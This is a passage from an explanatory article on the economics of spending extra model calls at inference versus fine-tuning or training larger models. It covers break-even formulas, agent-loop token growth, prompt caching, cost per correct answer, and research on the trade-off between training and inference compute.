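# Extra model calls at inference against larger or fine-tuned models: what each costs and what each buys

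## Paying once in training or paying at every question

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. It reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a short word or part of a longer one, and it produces its output one token at a time. A model call is one request to the model, including its input and output. The quality of the answer depends on computation both in training, which developers do once, and at inference, when the model runs on each question. Within limits, more computation at one stage can replace computation at the other, so a developer who wants better answers can build a better model or use more computation per question with an existing one.

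Training has stages. In pre-training, the first and largest, the model learns to predict the next token across billions or trillions of tokens of text. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a much smaller set of examples from one task or domain, such as a few thousand medical questions with good answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards the model for outputs that pass a check, such as a correct final number or a program that runs. Developers use RL to make reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

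The simplest way to spend more at inference is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. Longer reasoning also costs more, because the model generates more tokens. The scaffold (or harness) can add to the cost too. It is the software around a model that prompts it, gives it tools, manages what it reads and decides when to call it again. A model in a scaffold that takes actions over several steps, such as searching the web or editing files, is an agent, and it can turn one question into dozens of calls. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, sorts the common techniques by whether they shift costs toward training or inference. Training a small model for longer than usual, or on a stronger model's outputs, raises the training bill and lowers the inference bill. Repeated sampling, search and step-by-step reasoning do the reverse.

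Providers charge for inference by the token. According to OpenAI's help pages, the charge for a call is the total for its input tokens, cached input tokens (text the provider has recently processed and stored) and output tokens, each billed at its own rate. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in December 2026, according to the company's documentation page *Prompt caching*. At those rates, a call that reads 2,500 tokens and writes 500 costs one cent, half for input and half for output.

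### The break-even volume

Let F be the one-off cost of preparing a system, N the number of questions it will answer, k the number of calls per question and c the cost of a call. Then

total cost = F + N × k × c

Now take two systems that answer equally well. One uses an off-the-shelf model, costs nothing up front and needs k calls at c each. The other costs F to fine-tune and then answers in a single call at a price c′. The two bills are equal when N × k × c = F + N × c′, which gives the break-even volume:

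N* = F / (k × c − c′)

Suppose the first system makes 20 calls per question at $0.01 each, or $0.20 in total, while fine-tuning costs $30,000 and the resulting model answers each question in one $0.02 call. The fine-tuned model saves $0.18 per question, so it takes about 167,000 questions ($30,000 / $0.18) to recover the cost of fine-tuning. With fewer questions, the extra calls cost less.

The break-even volume depends heavily on k. If five calls were enough, the saving would shrink to $0.03 a question and the break-even volume would rise to a million questions; with two calls, the fine-tune would never repay its cost. Falling token prices also favour the extra calls, because they shrink the saving but leave F unchanged. If the price of both systems' calls halved, N* would double to about 333,000.

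Most of F probably pays for people to collect the examples, check them and test the result, rather than for computation. OpenAI's public price list, *Flagship models*, gives a price of $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1. At that price, $30,000 would buy 1.2 billion tokens, far more than a few thousand examples contain.

A fine-tune also has a limited life. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with the base models underneath them, and GPT-4.1 goes on January 14, 2027. A fine-tune that serves for one year has to answer about 460 questions a day to reach 167,000. The company has in any case closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers, and from January 6, 2027 existing customers can start no new jobs either. Developers can still fine-tune open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and there the owner decides when to retire the result. (The $30,000 here is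 a round number for illustration; researchers have published break-even volumes from real medical and laboratory tasks.)

### How the bill grows with the number of calls

Calls that run side by side are the easy case: 20 independent calls cost 20 times as much as one. Agents are harder, because a model keeps no memory between calls. At every step the scaffold has to send the instructions again, together with everything that has happened so far. If the fixed prompt has S tokens and each step adds a tokens of output and tool results, the call at step t reads S + a × (t − 1) tokens, and T steps together read

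T × S + a × T × (T − 1) / 2

With S = 5,000 and a = 2,000, a run of 10 steps reads 140,000 tokens. A run of 50 steps reads 2.7 million, or 19 times as many tokens for five times the steps. The quadratic term comes entirely from resending the whole history. *Green SARC* (2026) contains the same derivation for loops of several agents, and *Agentic Context Management* (2026) has a near-identical one for conversations. In *Green SARC*, capping what each step could pass along at 360 tokens made the growth linear and cut the total by a factor of 4.7 at 40 steps.

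With a large starting prompt, even a short run uses many tokens. In one *TokenCast* (2026) case, Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, had to answer a multiple-choice question about long documents and save the answer to a file. It produced an answer in its first call, but the write failed because the file already existed. Fixing this took five more calls, each of which reread the prompt of roughly 130,000 tokens. Input made up 99.7% of the run's 787,465 tokens.

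Prompt caching takes much of the sting out of this. When a model reads a prompt it computes intermediate results for every token, and those results depend only on the text that comes before. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, the provider can reuse the stored results and process only what is new. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to write text into the cache for five minutes. Reading it back costs a tenth of the input price on most of its models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. For the loop above, at the prices of Claude Opus 5.5 ($4 per million input tokens, $5 for cache writes, $0.20 for cache reads), the input bill comes to this:

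| Steps | Input tokens read | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140,000 | $0.56 | $0.14 |
| 50 | 2.7 million | $10.80 | $1.03 |
| 100 | 10.4 million | $41.60 | $3.05 |

The quadratic term remains, but at a much lower price. Up to about 50 steps, most of the input bill is for new text; beyond that, rereading old text is again the larger part. Very long histories can also incur a surcharge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists double input and cache rates for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, which the example loop would exceed at step 135.

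Caching works only on an exact match from the start of the prompt. A timestamp in the first line, or a change to the list of tools, makes the provider reprocess everything after it. Cached text expires after five minutes without use, so if an agent waits ten minutes for a test suite, the developer pays full price again unless they have bought the one-hour version, where writes cost twice the input price. Trimming the history also breaks the match. If a scaffold keeps only the latest 15,000 tokens of history and drops the oldest text at each step, it sends far fewer tokens over 50 steps, but most of them no longer match the cache. The input bill comes to about $2.70, against $1.03 for the full cached history. By the same arithmetic, trimming becomes cheaper only at around 250 steps.

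Parallel calls can also share a cached prompt, but Anthropic warns that the cache entry becomes available only once the first response has started. If the 20 one-cent calls from the break-even example all read the same 2,500 tokens, and the other 19 wait for the first response to start, the cost per question falls from $0.20 to about $0.11. The break-even volume for the fine-tune then nearly doubles, to about 330,000 questions.

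Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured the saving from caching on web-research agents with a 10,000-token fixed prompt. They tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 40 sessions for each caching setting. The best setting for each model cut the bill by 80% on GPT-5.2, 79% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46% on GPT-4o and 41% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Caching only the fixed prompt did about as well as caching everything, probably because that prompt was large relative to the history. In a loop like the one in the table, where history makes up nine tenths of the input at 50 steps, caching the fixed prompt alone would save little.

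### Cost per correct answer

The break-even formula assumed two systems that are right equally often, which is seldom true. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, folded accuracy into the price. If an attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R, and attempts are independent, it takes 1/R attempts on average to get a correct answer, so

cost per correct answer = C / R

A model that costs $0.05 an attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs $0.20 per success on average. One that costs $0.30 an attempt and succeeds nine times in ten costs $0.33 per success, so the weaker model is cheaper.

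Majority voting looks poor by this measure. Erol and colleagues applied three and four votes to a set of 2024 models on six benchmarks, from two-digit addition to competition mathematics, and voting did not lower the cost of a correct answer on any of them. This is unsurprising, because three votes cost three times as much as one and so lower the cost per correct answer only if they more than triple the success rate. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time and its wrong answers are all the same, a vote among three raises its success rate to about 65%, but the cost per correct answer rises from 1.67 to 4.6 times the cost of one call. Asking the model to revise its own answer did better in some cases, with a 25% saving on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

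C / R can be badly misleading unless someone recognizes the correct answer when it arrives and stops paying. Erol and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, to pick answers at random on GPQA Diamond, which is multiple choice. Each guess cost so little that the cost per correct answer was $0.00021, compared with $8.07 for the best real entry, OpenAI's o1 with a human expert to fall back on. The random guesses are useless, because a person given them can't tell which quarter of them are correct.

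So the formula holds where a cheap and reliable check exists, such as a test suite for a program. Where checking costs money, the cost per correct answer becomes (C + V) / R, where V is the cost of judging one attempt. Erol and colleagues left verification out of their main results, though their framework can include it. If each attempt needs a $5 expert review, the strong model above becomes the cheaper of the two, at $5.89 per correct answer against $20.20 for the weak one. Where nobody can check the answers, retrying gains nothing. The choice then depends on how often the single delivered answer is right and how much a wrong one costs, and voting may well be worth its price.

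### Expected use and the best size of model

A model's developer faces the same choice between F and c on a larger scale, but here both depend on the model's size, meaning its number of parameters (the values that training sets). By the standard approximation, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and inference about two. A smaller model therefore takes less computation on every question, but needs more training text to reach the same quality.

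How much more text follows from a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs. The best-known is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. For a model with P parameters and D training tokens it predicts

loss = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

where loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Many pairs of P and D give the same loss. The pair with the cheapest training has roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and for some years developers treated that ratio as the target. It is the right target for a model that nobody is going to use much.

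*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) finds the parameter count P and training data D that minimise total training and inference operations at a fixed loss. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens over its life. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for longer matches that quality. Its smaller size saves about 2.4 × 10²² operations at inference and the extra training adds about 0.7 × 10²², so the total falls by 17%. As expected use grows, the best model gets smaller relative to the Chinchilla model of the same quality. At 7-billion quality and 100 billion tokens of use, it has 6 billion parameters. At 30-billion quality and 10 trillion tokens, it has 13.6 billion, is trained on 2.84 times the usual data, and saves 28% of total operations.

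Sardana and colleagues then trained 47 models of up to 6 billion parameters to test whether quality keeps rising so far from the usual ratio. Quality kept rising, up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for their smallest model, but more slowly than the Chinchilla constants predict. The savings above rest on those constants, so they are probably somewhat too high. Achieving them also requires the developer to guess demand before training starts. Meta went far beyond the Chinchilla ratio when it trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, close to 1,900 per parameter.

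All of this assumed one call per question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the number of calls, k. It gives each model the same inference budget, so a small model can make more attempts than a large one, and counts a question as solved if any attempt is right. The best model was then even smaller than with one call. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model with about 27 attempts per question solved 49.9%, against 27.3% for a 455-million-parameter model with about two attempts, both trained on the same compute. None of the models reached a billion parameters, and on some tasks even the best ones solved under 2% of questions. The scoring also assumes a perfect checker, so the result applies only to questions where one is available.

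Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* sets out a general argument behind these results. Suppose that increasing training compute tenfold cuts inference compute tenfold at equal quality. A developer who uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could then use 10 for each, reducing the total from 101 units to 20. Total compute would be lowest when training and inference use about equal amounts. How far this one-for-one exchange holds is an empirical question, and the answer varies considerably between tasks and techniques.

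### Price, compute and waiting time

The c in the formula can stand for dollars, arithmetic operations or seconds, which do not rise in proportion to one another. Sardana and colleagues give the example of a standard 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that, for 2 trillion tokens of use, needs only 1.3% more operations than the compute-optimal model of equal quality, yet costs 36% more in dollars than the cheapest one. The gap arises because chips run closer to their theoretical speed on some tasks than on others. They reach 40 to 60% of it during training and come close to that when processing input, because they handle a whole prompt in one pass. Output tokens come one after another, so the chip spends most of its time waiting on memory and may reach about 1%. An operation therefore costs far more in dollars when generating output than when processing input or training. List prices partly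 reflect this difference. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

The same model can also have different prices. OpenAI sells an Ultrafast version of GPT-6.2 Astra at three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027, and takes 40% off eligible requests that can wait up to eight hours. Anthropic takes half off work submitted in batches. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 at the same input price of $10 per million tokens, but a cache read costs $1.00 on one and $0.25 on the other. An agent that often rereads its history would cost much less to run at the lower cache price, but the price list doesn't show whether it would also use less computation. Comparisons in dollars therefore go out of date faster than comparisons in tokens, and neither measures compute exactly.

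Waiting time depends on whether calls can run in parallel. Twenty parallel calls cost 20 times as much as one but take little longer than the slowest of them, whereas an agent's fifty calls have to run one after another. Caching reduces the wait less than it reduces the bill. Lumer and colleagues found that it shortened the wait for the first token by 6 to 31%, and on GPT-4o, caching the full history lengthened the wait by 9%. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) reports the total output tokens of each run because, once the cache is working, the time spent writing output matters most for an autonomous agent. Erol and colleagues note that majority voting, which did not lower the dollar cost of a correct answer, can become very effective if time is the scarce resource, since the votes run at once.

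## How much extra inference replaces ten times the training compute

The argument for spending equal compute on training and inference rests on the assumption that ten times more training compute cuts the inference needed for the same quality to a tenth. Researchers have measured this tradeoff on a board game, on programming and mathematics problems, and on the published scores of public models. In most of these measurements, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 10 to 30 times more inference to match the model trained with the full amount. Beyond some point, extra inference adds almost nothing, and only more training raises the score.

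These studies count compute in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a chip carries out.

### Search against training in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombic board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones chose Hex because changing the size of the board makes the game easier or harder. The networks were trained with AlphaZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. Before each move, AlphaZero searches a tree of possible continuations and calls the network once per node, so the number of nodes plays the same role as the number of calls, k, to a language model.

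Jones trained about 200 networks, from a single neuron up to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and saved 2,800 snapshots. Snapshots for the same board size played each other 1,024 times. Jones converted the results to Elo, the chess rating scale, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives their chances of winning. Ten times more training compute added about 500 points, so a player with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two games in three.

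During training every network searched 64 nodes per move. On the 9 × 9 board Jones then let the snapshots search anywhere from 1 to 512 nodes and looked for combinations of training and playing compute that reached the same rating. On logarithmic axes these combinations lie on straight lines. Each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the compute needed at play time by a factor of about 15:

compute at play time = constant × (training compute)^−1.18

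The exponent is the base-10 logarithm of 15, so a player trained with a hundredth of the compute needs about 225 times the search. The line ends at a search of one node, because a player has to call the network at least once.

Jones had expected play to need much less compute than training, and was surprised at how easily one kind of compute replaced the other. Jones suggests this is because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up. The rate also compares multiples of compute, and fifteen times the compute of a single move is still tiny beside that of a training run.

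Training took about 500 GPU-hours in all, and the largest networks used around 10¹⁷ FLOP of it, a hundred million times less than a language model trained with 10²⁵. Hex also has exact rules and a definite winner, which makes it well suited to search. The figure of 15 is therefore weak evidence about chatbots until someone measures the same tradeoff in them.

### Five techniques and the span of each

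Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated and extended the Hex experiment in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, a report for Epoch AI, and fitted curves to other researchers' data for several more techniques. For each technique, they estimated the span, the range over which training and inference compute trade at a marginal rate better than 6 to 1. The table gives the widest spans they found, converted to factors. The last column gives the average rate each span implies.

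| Technique | Measured on | Change in training compute | Change in inference compute | Inference per tenfold of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more training text | Language | 16× | 5× | 4× |
| Pruning | Vision | about 10× | about 10× | about 10× |
| Tree search | Hex | 40× | 40× | 10× |
| Many samples, few submissions | Programming | 10× | 28× | 28× |
| Many samples, all checked | Programming | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 100× |

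The techniques in the top two rows can only shift compute from inference to training. Pruning, for instance, deletes the smallest weights of a trained network and then retrains the rest. Removing a fifth of the weights per round until a tenth are left takes about 4.5 times the original training compute. The techniques in the other three rows can shift compute either way.

The two programming rows come from AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 model for programming contests. If the system may submit only ten programs, a filter has to choose them, and accuracy levels off when the filter can no longer find the good ones. If a test suite checks every program, more attempts keep helping. But Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in the millionfold figure, because it extends their fitted curve over twice the range of the data. Minerva, Google's model for mathematics, also levelled off even when every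 answer counted. They expected few economically important tasks to have checks that are this easy to run, and named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

On a chart of training compute against inference compute per answer, the combinations that reach a given score form a roughly L-shaped curve. Near the corner, a developer can trade one kind of compute for the other. Along one arm, the model already uses as little inference as it can, so more training no longer reduces the inference compute per answer. Along the other, more inference no longer makes up for missing training.

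In Hex, the amount of search needed to replace training compute depends on the player's strength. For weak players, cutting training compute by a factor of ten takes about 40 times as much search. Close to perfect play it takes roughly five times as much, and Jones's figure of 15 times lies in between. At perfect play, training can no longer replace all of the search, because a larger network alone never gets much beyond 500 Elo points below perfect.

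Techniques that work by different mechanisms can add up. In Hex, combining search with a smaller network trained for longer gave a span close to the sum of the two separate spans. Pruning and overtraining probably interfere with each other because both shrink the model. Tree search and resampling probably do too, because both make repeated calls. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to span at most two or three orders of magnitude, unless answers are easy to check. Two orders of magnitude was roughly the gap in training compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4. On some tasks, then, a developer willing to pay for the inference could get next-generation performance from an existing model.

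They thought developers would seldom offer this to the public, and a rough calculation supports them. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and takes about 3 × 10¹¹ to produce a token. If OpenAI had trained it with a tenth of that compute and made up the difference at the Hex rate, each token would have taken about 15 times as much compute. Training would have used 2.7 × 10²³ fewer FLOP, but each token would have used about 4.2 × 10¹² more, so the extra inference would have cancelled the saving after about 64 billion tokens. OpenAI was generating around 100 billion tokens a day when Epoch AI wrote its analysis of how to split compute.

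### A small model against one 14 times larger

In most uses of a language model, nobody has the right answer to check against. Snell, Lee and colleagues studied that situation in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), using Google's PaLM 2-S* model and MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. They had 12,000 problems for training and 500 for testing, and compared two ways of using extra inference.

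One was revision, where the model reads its earlier answers and writes a better one. Off-the-shelf models do this badly, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S* on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. Even then, a naive chain of revisions turned about 38% of correct answers back into wrong ones, so they used a verifier or a majority vote to pick one answer from the whole chain.

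The other was search, in which a separate trained model, the verifier, scores each step of a solution. In a typical search, the program samples several first steps, keeps the quarter with the highest scores, extends each of those in several ways, and repeats until the solutions are complete. The team trained the verifier without human graders by having the language model continue from intermediate steps and using the results to estimate how likely each step was to lead to a correct answer.

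The best method depended on how hard the question was for the model. Snell and colleagues sorted the test questions into five equal groups, from easiest to hardest, by how often PaLM 2-S* got them right in 2,048 attempts. On easy questions, using the whole budget for successive revisions worked best. On harder ones, a mixture of fresh attempts and revisions did better. Search helped in the third and fourth groups, but a large search budget lowered accuracy on easy questions, apparently because the search found incorrect solutions that scored well, some of them padded with repetitive steps. No method made much progress on the hardest group. Choosing the best method for each group gave about the same accuracy as best-of-k (drawing k answers and keeping the one the verifier scores highest) with up to four times fewer samples, for example 16 instead of 64.

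Next they compared this with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once. They assumed it had the same amount of training text, so that its training and its inference both cost M = 14 times as much. To match its total compute, the small model may use

M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

times its normal inference. R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its life divided by the number of tokens in its pre-training. The 3 appears because training takes three times as many operations per token as inference. If R is 0.16, the small model can use about 258 times its normal inference. At 0.79 the allowance is 63 times, and at 22, the case of a heavily used product, it is only 16. Each token of the larger model costs 14 times as much, so in units of that model's inference the three allowances are about 18, 4.5 and 1.1.

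On easy questions the small model, trained with a fourteenth of the compute, generally won even with the smallest inference allowance, so it needed hardly any extra inference compute per question. On medium questions extra inference was usually the better choice when R was low. The larger model won on the hardest questions, and at high R it also won on moderately hard ones. A single average exchange rate would be misleading, because within one benchmark extra inference replaces training compute very efficiently on some questions and not at all on others.

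The set-up favoured the small model in several ways. The comparison grouped questions by difficulty using the true answers, which nobody has in practice. Snell and colleagues also tried groups based on the verifier's scores, which did nearly as well in most of their tests. Both methods took 2,048 samples per question, eight times the largest allowance, and the comparison left out that compute. They note that a real system could reuse the samples for the search. The formula also leaves out the compute for fine-tuning the model for revision and for training and running the verifier. The larger model got no extra inference, and adding parameters without adding training text is not the most efficient way to use 14 times the compute. A fairer test would probably have moved the dividing line toward the easy questions.

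*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, a 2025 follow-up, reports that with the right search strategy a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500, and a 3-billion-parameter model beat the same large model on AIME 2024, a harder competition. The best strategy again varied with the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the question. Both results, however, come from competition mathematics, where problems need little knowledge and much reasoning, which is also why Snell and colleagues chose MATH.

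### Public models grouped by training compute

By 2026 there were enough public models to look for the trade-off between training and inference compute in ordinary benchmark scores. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) did so in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, with a policy question in mind. A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The philosopher Toby Ord had argued that developers might get around limits of this kind by using more compute at inference, so that a model under the limit performs like one far above it.

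Ruiloba Portilla took scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, and estimates of training compute from Epoch AI. The analysis sorts models into bands of training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide, and into eight bands by the number of output tokens they used on a benchmark. It then averages the ten best scores for each combination of training band and token band. Joining these averages gives one curve per training band, which shows how many tokens models in that band need to reach a given score.

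To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens across the whole benchmark, and models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. The ratio is 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, though Ruiloba Portilla gives it as 1.4 orders, which would be a factor of 25. Both figures fall within the 1 to 2 orders that Villalobos and Atkinson had predicted for most language tasks, and 14.4 is almost exactly Jones's rate for Hex.

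The close match with Hex is probably a coincidence. Two models in bands labelled 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ can differ in training compute by a factor of 3 to 30, and the estimates for most closed models are uncertain. Token counts also overstate the extra inference compute, because a smaller model uses fewer FLOP per token. If parameters grow with the square root of training compute, following the Chinchilla scaling law, the 10²⁵ model has about three times as many parameters. The smaller model would then use only about 4.6 times as much compute to generate 14.4 times as many tokens.

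Release date is a worse problem, because models with more training compute may also be newer. When Ruiloba Portilla grouped the same scores by half-year, newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens. If the 10²⁵ models are newer on average, some of their lead comes from better data and training methods, but the curves include it in the effect of compute. Replacing ten times the training compute would then take less than 14.4 times the tokens.

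The bias could also run the other way, because token counts depend on date too, and the first reasoning models appeared only in late 2024. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a run of 1.6 million tokens can amount to 8,000 tokens per question and almost certainly comes from a reasoning model. A run of 111,300 tokens is at most about 560 per question, the length of an ordinary chat answer. The comparison may therefore be between recent small models that reason at length and larger models, some of them older, that barely reason. Large models trained as recently as the small ones might reach 70% with even fewer tokens, which would raise the rate. The pooled scores are not enough to determine which bias is larger.

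Other measurements suggest that date matters a lot. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so it roughly gauges pre-training quality. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, still rose about half as fast over time as the best open-weight scores (52%, 95% interval 35 to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for closed models.

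Pre-training progress has not been steady either. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the perplexity of the company's base models. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to those figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Their chart plots perplexity against release date, not compute, so it doesn't separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. Still, two models released a year apart can differ greatly.

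The cleanest way to avoid the date problem is to compare models that one developer released together. OpenAI published gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and Epoch AI estimates that the larger one took nine times as much training compute. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. The smaller model uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters, and the larger uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion. Generating a token with the larger model therefore takes only about 1.4 times as much compute, so token counts are a reasonable proxy for inference compute.

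The 120b model scored higher than the 20b model at every token budget. Ruiloba Portilla measured how much each gained from longer reasoning by comparing low and high reasoning effort. On SciCode, a benchmark of programming problems from scientific research, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one, so more reasoning widened the gap between them. On tau2-bench, where the model handles simulated customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more, so inference could replace some of the missing training. The larger model's advantage per token tended to be greater on harder benchmarks. Each gain was estimated from only two effort settings, so the 5.15 could easily be far off, but the direction agrees with what Snell and colleagues found on their hardest questions.

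### Where the trade runs out

Extra inference won't supply a fact the model never learned. Snell and colleagues expected it to help most when a model already has the knowledge a question needs, and Villalobos and Atkinson's general rule excludes tasks that depend on specific facts. Sampling again helps only if the model has some chance of producing a right answer. If the verifier makes mistakes, a longer search also has more chances to find a wrong answer that scores well, as happened on the easy MATH problems.

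In *OckBench*, a benchmark of reasoning efficiency, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B answered 21.5% of questions correctly and wrote 116,200 tokens on average. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a much larger model from the same family, answered 67.5% correctly with 26,200 tokens, less than a quarter as many. The smaller model probably also used more compute, because it has 9 billion parameters and the larger one activates only about 17 billion for each token. This example falls on the flat arm of the L, where more tokens increase the cost without improving accuracy.

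Near the corner, either the larger model or the smaller one with more inference can win. *EdgeReasoning* (2025) tested versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 small enough to run on a single low-power device. In one comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote 811 tokens on average beat a 14-billion-parameter one limited to short answers of about 92. In another, the 14-billion model beat the 8-billion one with 374 tokens against 811. Size isn't the only difference, since the 8-billion model is derived from Llama and the 14-billion one from Qwen.

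How many tokens a model can make use of also depends on how its developer trained it. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) tested several models at different maximum reasoning lengths on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Qwen3-235B stopped improving at about 48,000 tokens. The two gpt-oss models were behind it at shorter lengths but kept improving up to their limits and overtook it. Ruiloba Portilla found that the number of tokens at which public models' scores peak has generally grown since 2024. Scores still levelled off in every half-year, and the run with the most tokens was usually not the best.

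There is also a limit to how much inference compute extra training can replace. Developers have been making models smaller and training them on more text. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the typical model's size relative to the Chinchilla recommendation shrinks by about 42% a year. At some point a model is too small to absorb what the extra text contains, and Ruiloba Portilla cites one estimate that puts this limit at about 30% of the Chinchilla size. Below that size, developers need some way other than more training to make answers cheaper.

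### Fitting training and sampling together

Within the span, a developer who knows the exchange rate can work out how to divide a compute budget. Epoch AI shows that if t orders of magnitude of training compute replace i orders of magnitude of inference, the split that uses the least total compute gives a share i / (t + i) to training and t / (t + i) to inference, where inference is the total over every question the model will answer. At the Hex rate, training gets 54%. Ruiloba Portilla's 1.4 orders of magnitude would make it 58%, and 1.2 would make it about 54%, so the discrepancy in that post hardly matters here. Even for code with a test suite, where six orders of magnitude of inference replace three of training, training gets only 67%. One share would be more than ten times the other only if i were more than ten times t or less than a tenth of it.

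The rule takes the rate as given, while newer work tries to predict it by fitting one formula to models of many sizes and to many numbers of attempts. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicts a model's pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, from its pre-training compute. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, pass-at-k rose more steeply with pre-training compute when k was larger. Extra training therefore helped more when the system sampled heavily, much as the larger gpt-oss model gained more from extra reasoning on SciCode. This means that training and inference reinforce each other over part of the range, although they can also replace each other.

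That work forecasts how a given model will do and doesn't look for the best model to train. Roberts and colleagues, who found that small, heavily overtrained models win when a system samples repeatedly, set up the full optimisation. They add one term to the Chinchilla formula:

loss = E + A / P^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

P is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, while G and γ are fitted constants. The loss now measures how unlikely the model is to answer a question correctly in at least one of k attempts. Each attempt takes about 2P operations per token, so a fixed inference budget C allows k = C / 2P attempts. The compute for one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model gives a 1-billion-parameter model 70 attempts. A smaller model raises the second term and lowers the last one, and it can be trained on more tokens with the same training budget.

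The formula also shows why the span is limited. Increasing k can remove only the last term, so if a bigger model's advantage in the two middle terms is larger than G, no number of attempts will make up for it. Roberts and colleagues fitted a second version, which treats questions as varying in difficulty and models the chance of success on each. In that version accuracy keeps rising toward 100% as k grows, but more and more slowly. The two versions therefore give different predictions for very large numbers of attempts, just as the results for AlphaCode and Minerva differed in the data that Villalobos and Atkinson collected.

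To test the formulas, Roberts and colleagues fitted them to 85 models trained near the Chinchilla ratio and predicted the results of 21 heavily overtrained ones. The formula with the extra term was off by 2.8% and the one without it by 8.4%, and both predicted better results than the models achieved. Small models also kept their advantage after fine-tuning. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, a fine-tuned 149-million-parameter model solved 56.1% within the inference budget, while a 901-million-parameter model pre-trained with the same compute solved 29.0%. The best amount of overtraining was somewhat lower after fine-tuning, which fits earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

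Besides pre-training and inference, compute can go to reinforcement learning (RL). *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a joint law for pre-training and RL, and uses it to predict the outcome of 400 ways of dividing each of 260 compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP. The best share for RL rises with the total budget, while the best amount of pre-training text stays close to the Chinchilla recommendation. Roberts and colleagues arrive at a very different amount of text because they count the compute used for each attempt at inference, which the RL calculation leaves out.

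The trade-off between RL and longer reasoning looks much less favourable to training. In Toby Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts, matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more RL compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that this estimate rests on a few points from charts without numbers on one axis. Roberts and colleagues plan to build post-training into their law and test it on larger models.

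## Many attempts at one question

Much of the inference compute in these trade-offs goes to asking a model the same question many times. A system can then check each answer and keep one that passes, or it can take a majority vote. The number of calls, k, has very different effects in the two cases.

Suppose one attempt is right with probability p and attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

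chance that at least one is right = 1 − (1 − p)^k

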